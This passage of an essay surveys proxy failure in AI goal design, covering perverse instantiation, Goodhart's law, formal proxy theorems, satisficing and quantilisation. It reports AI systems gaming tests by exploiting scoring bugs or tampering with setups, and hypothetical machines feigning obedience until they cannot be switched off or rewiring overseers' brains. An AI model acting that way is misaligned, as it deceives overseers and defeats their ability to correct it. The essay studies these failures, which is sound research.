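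Paralysing people's faces could also defeat the machine's goal if people could no longer eat and stopped smiling when they died. A machine that predicted this would feed them through tubes, which would preserve their smiles without making them any happier.

Unlike the machine, the designers were aiming at happiness. If people would have been happier had the designers never built the machine, then their pursuit of happiness defeated itself, even though the machine met its own goal.

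### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that these stories are incoherent. His title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip. If a person seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, most of us would question her sanity, so Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

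1. An intelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, some of its information is out of date, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip conflicts with what they intended, and that an error in its design has led it to this plan.
3. If it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its conclusion as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
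4. The doctrine contradicts what the machine knows about itself, so no coherent intelligent machine would behave in this way.

The usual reply denies step 3. Bostrom writes, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would have reason to heed a warning that the drip would stop working after a week, because that affects how much pleasure it will produce. If the programmers say only that they had something else in mind, it can believe them and still carry on. Similarly, a tax lawyer can exploit a loophole without contradicting herself, even if she knows exactly what the legislators intended.

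Bostrom thinks such a machine would care about the programmers' intentions only as far as they were useful. It might study them carefully to appear obedient until nobody could switch it off.

Loosemore is more persuasive about how people might design a machine. In the stories, the designers try hard to make the machine benevolent, and they could add code that compares its plans with their stated intentions. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them.

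The answer depends on how the designers write the check. A strict rule to ask first would forbid the rewiring. But if the programmers' approval is one more quantity to increase, rewiring might be the best way to increase it. In Loosemore's preferred design, many weak constraints would act on the machine's decisions at once, as he believes they do in human minds, so one badly worded goal would have less influence.

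This may well be a safer design. Loosemore also claims that a machine built in the rigid way would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself this way, which is much harder to believe. Its present criterion would give it a reason to do so only if it expected the new design to produce more pleasure.

Bostrom's designers had to define happiness in code before they had a machine that understood the word. Engineers today have an advantage, because language models learn a good deal about what people mean by "happiness" from ordinary text, long before they are superintelligent. Designers could try to use that knowledge to state the goal, but they would still have to make the machine act on it.

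### Better goals and welcome surprises

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a different reason for hope. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to pursue as it stands. Someone has to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to work out what its goal is.

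Petersen argues that the machine can learn which final goals are better by aiming at coherence, adjusting its beliefs and its possible goals until they fit together. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want. The proposal is a reply to the objection that the machine would need a standard for comparing final goals, and that this standard would then be its real final goal.

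Coherence alone would not make a machine kind, since a tyrant could coherently want everyone to suffer. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. Software can split and copy itself, so a machine would see no sharp distinction between its future self and a descendant that pursues the same goal. It would care whether such descendants carried on its work. By the same reasoning, it would see itself as carrying on the work of the people who built it, and would ask why they wanted paperclips. Their goals are connected with other people's goals. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would reason much as ethics requires.

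The step from descendants to ancestors seems the weakest. A woman who wants her children to keep the family firm may know why her grandfather founded it and still run it for different reasons. Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy and dimensions, a machine might maximise copies of it without having to work out what a paperclip is for. He estimates a chance of about 30% that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

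Wolf-Brenner (2021), in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, questions the idea of perverse instantiation. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they haven't thought of, and so can't have intended. If every unintended solution were perverse, an engineer who asked for a lighter bridge would have to reject every design she hadn't thought of.

The objection shows that "unintended" is too broad. The engineer would be delighted by a strange new shape that carried the traffic, and horrified by a bridge that was light because it had no railings, though she had imagined neither. The test should be whether she would accept the design once she understood it. That is clear enough for the railings and the paralysed faces, but less clear for the electrodes, because people who already had them might say they were delighted.

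### Passing the test and missing its purpose

All these stories assume that a machine pursues the goal its designers give it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training almost never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective. The system may be unable to represent the best solution, and engineers train it on limited data and stop before training has found the best version. For example, one image-recognition system learned to associate insects with leaves and could fail to recognise an insect against an unusual background. A machine trained to produce smiles might therefore pursue something that is neither smiles nor happiness.

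Present-day systems nevertheless offer some evidence that understanding an instruction may not be enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had cheated on its tasks. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up, without solving the problem. When asked, the models rejected such strategies and showed that they knew users would not want them.

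This is fairly direct evidence that a system can know what people mean and still not do it. It doesn't show that the models were thinking about users' wishes while they cheated, since a model can correctly answer a question about cheating without having considered it during the task. It also doesn't show that they had anything like the fixed goal of Bostrom's machine.

A model can pass a test and miss its purpose without cheating. *DevIntent* (2026) added tests to 49 programming problems for things a developer would want but had not stated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed 94.3% and 92.7% of the stated tests, but violated the unstated intent 54.5% and 63.5% of the time. They tended to repeat the same violation each time they attempted a given problem. One person decided what the developer had intended, so a different judge might have produced different figures. These failures look more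 like Hibbard's difficulty than Bostrom's, because the models may not have worked out what the developer wanted.

The cheating that METR described did not keep increasing as models became more capable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts how many tasks, across five sets for AI agents, each model completed by clearly exploiting the test. The rate generally rose from one release to the next, then fell with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the history of the code, where a solution may be stored, so some of the differences between them may reflect opportunity. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable systems must exploit their tests more often. It doesn't show whether the newer models care more about the purpose of a test or have only learned that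 this kind of cheating isn't rewarded.

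## When raising a partial measure lowers the value behind it

A proxy is a simpler or more measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the value they care about. A test is a proxy if a model can pass it without doing what the developer wanted. Research departments use a proxy when they count publications, because good research is hard to measure. The count is often useful because a department that publishes more has usually discovered more. But if the department rewards nothing else, its members may publish the same paper in several versions, and the research may get worse while the count goes up. Neth calls this proxy failure.

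The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Most people know a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

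Suppose a government wants slower population growth. It notices that more children are born where jewellers sell more wedding rings, so it restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales no longer predict births. The policy doesn't lower the birth rate, but it doesn't raise it either. Goodhart's law leaves open whether pursuing a measure will harm the value behind it or merely fail to help.

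### Large errors and high scores

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure M that equals the true goal G plus an error. It focuses on the options with the highest M, since a maximiser would choose among those. How good these options really are depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, very large errors are rare. As selection on M gets stricter, the correlation between M and G among the top options slowly falls towards zero, but G keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The planner with the untried plans was in this position. On average, her winning plan was better when she chose from 1,000 plans than when she chose from ten, although she also overestimated it more.

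Rare but enormous errors are more dangerous. Suppose an inspector ranks 1,000 schools by their exam results. The schools' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the results match it exactly, except that one school leaked the exam paper and scored 50 points too high. The top hundred schools have an average quality of about 9.5, but the school in first place is the one that cheated. If every school was equally likely to cheat, its expected quality is only 5. If bad schools were more likely to cheat, its expected quality is below 5, and the inspector would have done better to pick a school at random.

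El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. They suggest that when large errors are common enough, choosing from less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Choosing safely from the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

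So even when a proxy correlates well with a value in ordinary conditions, that is weak evidence about the option that scores highest on the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends testing a proxy under the kind of pressure it will later face, but adds that not every proxy becomes harmful.

### A robot with limited resources

A proxy can also fail when every measurement is accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a designer who measures some of the things she cares about perfectly and leaves out the rest. Their model has six parts:

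- A state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature is a number, and more of it is always better.
- True utility depends on every feature and represents everything the designer cares about.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises whenever one of those rises.
- Every feature uses up resources, and resources are limited, so only some combinations are feasible.
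- Each feature has a lower bound.
- A robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. Suppose beauty is missing from the proxy, and the robot has stopped while some beauty remains. It could remove a little of that beauty, which would free some resources without lowering the proxy, and spend them on happiness, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not yet as high as it could go, and the robot would not have stopped there. The robot removes beauty only because doing so frees resources it can use to raise the proxy.

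In the paper's example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. If the robot shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20 when all four features reach 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being drop to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their simulation, whichever two features they put in the proxy.

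Neth points out that the proof still works if the designer values none of the features in the proxy. A school that cares only about understanding might maximise exam scores because the two usually go together. If lesson time spent on one is taken from the other, maximising scores will reduce understanding to its minimum, and the correlation will disappear, as Goodhart predicted.

The proof assumes that features compete for resources. In a real town, however, beauty may make people happier, and clean water keeps them alive. A robot that maximised happiness would then have a reason to preserve both, but only as far as they made people happier. The sophisticated planner wanted somebody to mend the pumps for the same reason.

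### Happiness without beauty

Neth reduces the model to two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow only states in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before.

The best state has about 3.32 units of each feature and is worth 6.64. But beauty may be hard to measure, so suppose the designer tells the robot to maximise happiness alone. It ends at about (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. One possible route from (3, 3) looks like this:

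| Happiness | Beauty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the robot uses spare resources and the world improves. It then trades beauty for happiness at worse and worse rates, until giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

A designer who starts at (3, 3) loses 1.75 units of value, while one who starts at (2, 2), which is worth only 4, gains 0.25. The second designer was right to switch the robot on, although a better goal would have gained her far more. Neth defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the difference in value between the best feasible state and the state the proxy leads to, which here is about 2.4. If she could learn to measure beauty, and so maximise true value, by giving up less than 2.4 units, she should do so.

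Like the machine that maximised smiles, the robot does not defeat its own goal, and a hedonist would be content with the result. But someone who also values beauty for its own sake, and was using happiness as a proxy for both, loses value. If she starts at (3, 3), her pursuit of value defeats itself, because she would have had more value by doing nothing.

### How far a missing feature can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a condition under which an incomplete proxy is certain to do great harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. If we ignore the lower bounds, the states that resources allow and that are worth at least a given amount must form a closed and bounded set, whatever the amount. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push the world's value below that amount.

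If the condition holds, a robot with any incomplete proxy will end up at or below any given level of utility, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Suppose that beauty in the example could fall to −10, meaning extreme ugliness. The robot would end at about (4.32, −10), with a utility of −5.68. Compared with (4.25, 0), it would have gained 0.07 units of happiness and lost ten units of beauty.

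Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less value, or takes more resources, than the last. It fails when a trade keeps adding value however often it is repeated. In another example from Neth, resources limit x + y to 5, and value is x + 2y. A robot that maximises y alone gives up one unit of x for each unit of y. Each trade adds one unit of value, so the robot reaches the best feasible state even though its proxy leaves out x.

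Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure, because it guarantees harm only when lower bounds are low enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet the designer who starts at (2, 2) gains, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. If no world can be worse than a certain level, then every state that resources allow is at least that good. Without lower bounds, those states extend downwards without end, so they cannot form a bounded set. But a proxy can surely fail even if things can only get so bad. Neth shows this by squeezing the values in his example into the range 0 to 1 without changing their order. The best state stays the same and the robot still ends with no beauty, but Compactness no longer holds. Some philosophers also want to limit utility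 because unlimited utility leads to trouble with gambles like Cowen's.

Both objections seem right. They show that Compactness does not distinguish the proxies that fail from those that don't, though they don't refute the theorem.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. The robot drives all the missing features to their minimum, so it cannot end in a best state when this condition holds. In the example, the condition holds because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

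This condition is easy to accept. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources, and thinks the best settlement would give something to at least one of those the proxy leaves out. The condition could fail if the designer left out only features that are trivial or that use too many resources for what they contribute. But Minimal Balance does not prove much, because a robot that falls short of the best possible world may still be well worth using, as it is for the designer who starts at (2, 2).

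Actual Balance requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A robot that maximises the proxy must then make things worse. The condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. The theorem already shows that the features missing from the proxy will fall to their minimum, and the condition adds that the world would then be worse. The condition is still useful because it leads the designer to ask whether any gain in what the proxy measures could make up for that loss.

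Neth thinks the answer will often be no, because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. He mentions Chesterton's Fence, the principle that people should not remove something until they know why it is there. Much depends on what is missing. Extra income might make up for a town's loss of all its public sculpture, but hardly for the loss of all its drinking water. One vital omission is enough to satisfy the condition, so the condition becomes more plausible the more the designer has left out. It is least plausible when things are already terrible. A relief agency that counted only the food it delivered to a famine would probably leave people better off, whatever else it ignored.

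Both conditions also require less precise values than Compactness does, because the designer doesn't need to know how much better one state is than another. For Minimal Balance, she only needs to know which states are best, and for Actual Balance, she only needs to rank the states.

### A dilemma for decision theory

Under decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but they first have to choose one. Neth argues that this choice is a dilemma. A function that covers everything that matters may be accurate, but nobody can write it down. People can easily use a narrower one based on a few measurable things, such as money, but this leads to proxy failure. He concludes that consequentialist decision procedures are often self-defeating in the long run. He applies this conclusion to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible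 with limited resources, because he regards their metrics as proxies.

Whether maximising a measure defeats itself depends on what people are trying to achieve by it. Suppose a charity maximises the years of healthy life it saves per pound. This is indirectly self-defeating, in Parfit's sense, only if the years stand in for a wider good and pursuing them reduces that good.

The dilemma is most serious for someone who maximises one fixed function for a long time and with great power. A charity that chooses between two malaria programmes changes the world very little, so its metric will probably remain about as good a guide. Railton's distinction also helps, since the charity can judge its results by a broad idea of the good without using that idea to calculate what to do. But it still needs some other method for making decisions, and decision theory alone doesn't supply one.

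### One wrong value on a railway

Even a proxy that covers everything can be wrong about some states of the world. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (August 2026), Winter Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who check an agent's values before letting it act. The agent and the humans each give every state a value from 0 to 1, and the researchers accept the agent if the two values differ in a small enough share of states. A proxy counts as catastrophic if every way of maximising it leads to the worst state by human values.

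Suppose that the number of states is finite, that humans do not value them all equally, and that they regard none as perfect, with a value of 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the check as soon as the researchers tolerate a single wrong value. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

| Switch setting | Human value | Agent's value |
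|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans about three of the four settings but still crashes the trains. The same failure is possible with any number of states, because changing only the worst state's value to 1 produces a catastrophic proxy. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

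People who regard some states as perfect have a little more protection. If they also assign at least three different values to states, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other. Otherwise, the agent might settle on a state that really is perfect.

When the world can vary continuously, no check of this kind is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that one exists even if the researchers tolerate only tiny differences in value, and larger ones only very rarely. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst state, so researchers who test a sample of states will almost never find the spike.

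These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy could pass the check, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict check to serve people well. The danger depends on how errors arise. Suppose a mistake gives one of the four railway settings, chosen at random, a random value between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the mistake affects the crash setting (a one in four chance) and raises its value above 0.9 (a one in ten chance), so the overall chance of a crash is one in forty.

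Now suppose there are a million settings, the best is still worth 0.9, and the agent misjudges ten thousand of them, giving them random values. It will almost certainly rate one of these highest, so it will in effect set the switches at random. Real training doesn't spread errors evenly like this. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that it favours simple functions, but how likely this makes a catastrophic function depends on how simplicity is defined.

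### Every feature included, with the wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot ignored some features completely, but a proxy can also fail when it includes every feature people value. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that rise with each of these features but trade one for another at the wrong rate. They assume that every feature has an upper and a lower limit. A robot maximising such a proxy will reach a state in which no feature can rise unless another falls. There may be many such states, and Cross and colleagues prove that each of them, even the one people like least, can result from maximising some proxy of this kind. An agent that runs a restaurant might be designed to increase both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

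Applying this to the example with happiness and beauty suggests that the size of the mistake matters a great deal. Suppose the robot counts both features, but gives happiness too much weight:

| Weight of happiness relative to beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

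Doubling the weight of happiness reduces the value the designer gets by less than 0.2 units. She loses all the beauty only if the weight is wrong by a factor of 19 or more. Even then she keeps 4.25 units, because a robot whose goal gives positive weight to both features will never choose (0, 0), the worst state. A robot might choose it if its value for that one state were wrong. Including every feature therefore protects the designer here, even if the weights are rough. This protection could fail completely if no feature could rise from its level in the worst state without another falling, but Cross and colleagues consider such cases unnatural.

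### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent about her values for the agent to be safe. They consider goals that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal is much more dangerous, because it will rearrange the world to suit that goal. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and count anything below it as catastrophic.

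Let v be the safety threshold. Let q be the average result of maximising the best goal someone could choose while knowing nothing about the designer's values or the environment, plus half a standard deviation. For any particular outcome, a capable agent that tried to bring it about would have some chance of success, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the highest such chance. To stay at or above the threshold, the goal must contain at least

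(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The designer has to supply 1/p times as much because the agent may be unable to bring about the good outcome she describes, so she needs to describe many alternatives.

If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the part in brackets is about 2.33, so the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is easy to store. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive because they think good outcomes are far rarer than one in a billion. For an agent that maintains and runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, so the formula is better evidence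 of what the requirement depends on than of its size.

The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. But people's values are related, so anyone who knows that a blackout in January would be terrible can infer that one in February would be too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups.

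They argue that the requirement would probably still be huge. But they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which seems doubtful for large groups. An agent that runs an electricity grid can surely bring about some quiet day, even if it can't bring about one specified down to the last meter reading. If it can nearly always do that, p for the whole group of quiet days is close to 1, and the formula requires very little information.

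### How hard to push a proxy

If the designer cannot supply enough information, a less capable agent may serve her better. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", which states that, however little information she can supply, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than any uninformed agent could. The proof requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually work. It doesn't show how large the improvement would be or where to stop optimising.

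The robot that maximised happiness, for example, would have added 0.58 units of value if it had started at (3, 3) and stopped at (3.58, 3). Because it carried on to the end, it destroyed 1.75. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, since that would require a formal statement of the true goal. The designer used a proxy because she didn't have one. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. Their premise is convincing if it means that nobody can calculate the turning point, though people might still notice when things start to get worse.

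Most of these theorems concern a process that runs to its limit, so they leave open how soon the harm begins. A robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model might improve the world for a century before doing any damage. It might also destroy much beauty at the first step for a tiny gain in happiness, since the basic model does not require it to make efficient trades. Neth grants that long-run results cannot settle when the harm would begin, but worries that developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and that widespread use would multiply the harm.

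Neth cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues that give some evidence of a turning point in practice. Performance followed a similar curve as a system optimised a simplified model of the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how this happens in current models. Early in training, higher proxy rewards go with better answers. Stronger optimisation pushes a model towards unusual answers that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, and the model learns to look good without doing what its developers want. The survey adds that the model's performance rarely collapses altogether. This seems closer to the school that leaked its exam paper than to the robot that used up the beauty, because the highest scores increasingly come from the evaluator's mistakes.

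## Ways to pursue a value without naively maximising it

Nobody can calculate in advance when optimising a proxy will start to do harm, and a moderately capable agent sometimes does better than a very capable one. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways of choosing a plan other than picking the one with the highest score. A sophisticated maximiser would adopt some of these methods, just as she follows rules that serve her goal and shrinks estimates she has reason to distrust. Other methods require her to stop maximising or to value more than one thing.

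### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. People rarely have time to compare every option, so they set a threshold and take the first one that reaches it.

A maximiser can have good reasons to accept the first option that is good enough. Suppose a woman selling her house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. If she has an offer of r thousand pounds, waiting for one more gains her an average of (300 − r)²/200 thousand pounds, before subtracting the cost of waiting. The gain equals that cost when r is 280, so she makes the most money on average by accepting the first offer of at least £280,000.

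In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing that a person may reasonably take less than the best even when she knows she could have something better just as easily. For example, someone may turn down an afternoon snack she would have enjoyed because she is content without it. Slote extended this to morality. In one of his examples, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down. She picks the first cabin on the list that is large enough and in good repair, and Slote thinks she has done enough even though she didn't look for the best one.

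The manager in Slote's example may only have been saving time, which is consistent with maximising. His example of the person who declines a snack is a better test of whether it can be rational to choose less than the best, because nothing outweighs the pleasure she gives up. A hedonist who agrees with Slote can still rank options by pleasure, but she doesn't have to choose the top one.

Satisficing gives some protection against the optimiser's curse if the threshold is modest. The planner with a familiar plan worth 5 could have accepted it as good enough without looking at the hundred untried ones. If she had insisted on 6, she would have taken the first untried plan with an estimate above 6, and such plans are really worth only about 0.7 on average.

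A threshold can also be too high for any option to reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a program that learns by trying options with uncertain rewards. When no option reaches the threshold, the program never settles on one, so the paper compares this program with one that adjusts its threshold to what it observes. The woman with the house would likewise never settle on an offer if she held out for £310,000.

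Satisficing does not exclude bad plans either. A planner who wanted 150,000 units of pleasure would find the drug, managed comfort and the open town all good enough, so she would choose the drug if she thought of it first.

### A wine that never stops improving

Sometimes no option is best. In a 1983 puzzle quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves for ever. An immortal owner can always get a better drink by waiting another year, but if she always waits, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any date.

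Suppose the wine is worth 100 − 100/(t + 1) units after t years. It reaches 90 after nine years and 99 after ninety-nine, but never 100. She could decide that 90 is good enough and give up no more than 10 units. If the wine instead gained one unit every year without limit, no threshold would be close to the best, because for any date she chose, a later one would be a million units better. She should still choose a date, since by her own criterion any date is better than never. She must also stick to it, because when it comes, the case for waiting one more year will be just as strong.

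A maximiser has to settle for less than she could have had whenever the options have no maximum, as in Cowen's game. Real wine owners are rarely in this position. If the owner has a 5% chance of dying each year, planning to drink the wine after t years has an expected value of t × 0.95ᵗ, which is highest at about twenty years. The puzzle shows that "always choose the best" can't be a complete rule, but it gives mortal people little reason to turn down the best option when there is one.

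### Closing a clinic on a whim

Satisficing may permit too much. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the view and argues that they all allow people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that 150,000 units of pleasure count as good enough for the town, and the open town is on course for 165,000. Satisficing would then let a resident close the clinic on a whim, as long as the total stayed above 150,000. Unlike the woman who turned down the snack, who merely declined to seek more, this resident deliberately reduces the total.

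Some satisficers reply that people may do less than the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that this reply fails too. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) gives a qualified defence of a version designed to meet Bradley's objections.

*Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) offers a more radical repair by applying the idea of "good enough" to willpower. On this view, morality can demand only a limited amount of willpower, but a person must use that amount as well as she can. Chappell uses a separate theory of blameworthiness to set the limit. Leaving the clinic open takes no willpower, so the resident has no excuse for closing it. A man so spiteful that he could barely stop himself from closing it is a harder case, because doing the right thing would take him great effort.

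These versions answer the complaint that consequentialism is too demanding, but they don't make anyone's plans turn out better. A sophisticated maximiser might agree to blame only people who make too little effort, if blaming the others would do no good, but she would still say the others acted wrongly.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

The computer scientist Jessica Taylor wanted to limit how far a powerful machine could depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety institute where she worked, describes the method in her 2016 paper, which she called quantilising. It has four steps:

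1. List the available plans, and weight each by how likely an ordinary person would be to choose it.
2. Rank the plans by their expected score on the stated criterion.
3. Keep the highest-scoring plans that together make up a share q of the total weight.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its weight.

If q is 0.1, the machine picks only from the top tenth of plans. Each of those plans, including any harmful ones, becomes ten times as likely as it was among ordinary people. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary plans, or 1/q times in general. If ordinary plans do 0.001 units of harm on average, the limit is 0.01.

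Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans, and the highest-scoring one poisons the reservoir. A maximiser will certainly choose it. An ordinary person has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it, and the quantiliser has a one in 100 chance.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains why the random choice is essential. An agent that always chooses one plan has no protection if the harm is hidden in that plan. Penalising unusual plans doesn't remove the danger, because the agent still chooses a single plan.

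The designer has to decide how small to make q. Suppose that the scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that harm, in the same units, again averages 0.001:

| Share q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Score minus that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying ordinary people) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
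| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | about 0 |

A q of about 0.045 gives the best guarantee. Lowering q further barely raises the machine's score and quickly increases the possible harm. If all the plans had nearly the same score, the machine would do better to copy people.

Quantilising also addresses a weakness of satisficing. As MIRI points out, a machine that only has to reach a threshold might do so by building a maximiser. Ordinary people almost never do that, so a quantiliser would be unlikely to. But it would be just as unlikely to choose a brilliant plan that hardly anyone would think of.

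A maximiser who trusted her own probabilities would see no point in choosing at random, since the average of several plans can't be higher than the best of them. Quantilising is meant to guard against harms that she has left out of her estimates and can't assign probabilities to. A designer who cares only about happiness could still build a quantiliser if she thought it would produce more happiness than a machine that always chose the plan with the highest estimate. She would be using quantilising as a decision procedure while keeping happiness as her standard.

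### When ordinary plans aren't safe

The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the harm that ordinary plans do. If one ordinary plan in ten were disastrous, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 might choose only disastrous plans. Ordinary plans may also stop being safe when people know how they will be judged. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested paying teachers a fixed bonus if their pupils' results reached a threshold. Good teachers could then easily earn the bonus without teaching to the test. The post's author replied that all the teachers might still exploit the measure as far as they could.

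Repeated choices are another danger. Suppose that ordinary planners sell a park in one year out of twenty, and that selling one always raises the stated score. An ordinary planner has about a one in ten trillion chance of selling a park ten years running. A quantiliser that chooses separately each year, with q at 0.1, has an even chance of selling a park each year, so its chance of selling one in all ten years is about one in a thousand. With q at 0.05, it is certain to sell one every year. Choosing among whole ten-year programmes would restore the original guarantee, but would require predicting ten years ahead.

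The proof also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These average zero, so copying people is safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantiliser with q at 0.5 will choose a harmful plan every time. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only copying people has any guarantee. If hidden harms can never exceed some modest amount, maximising may be fine.

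### Picking the best of a few answers

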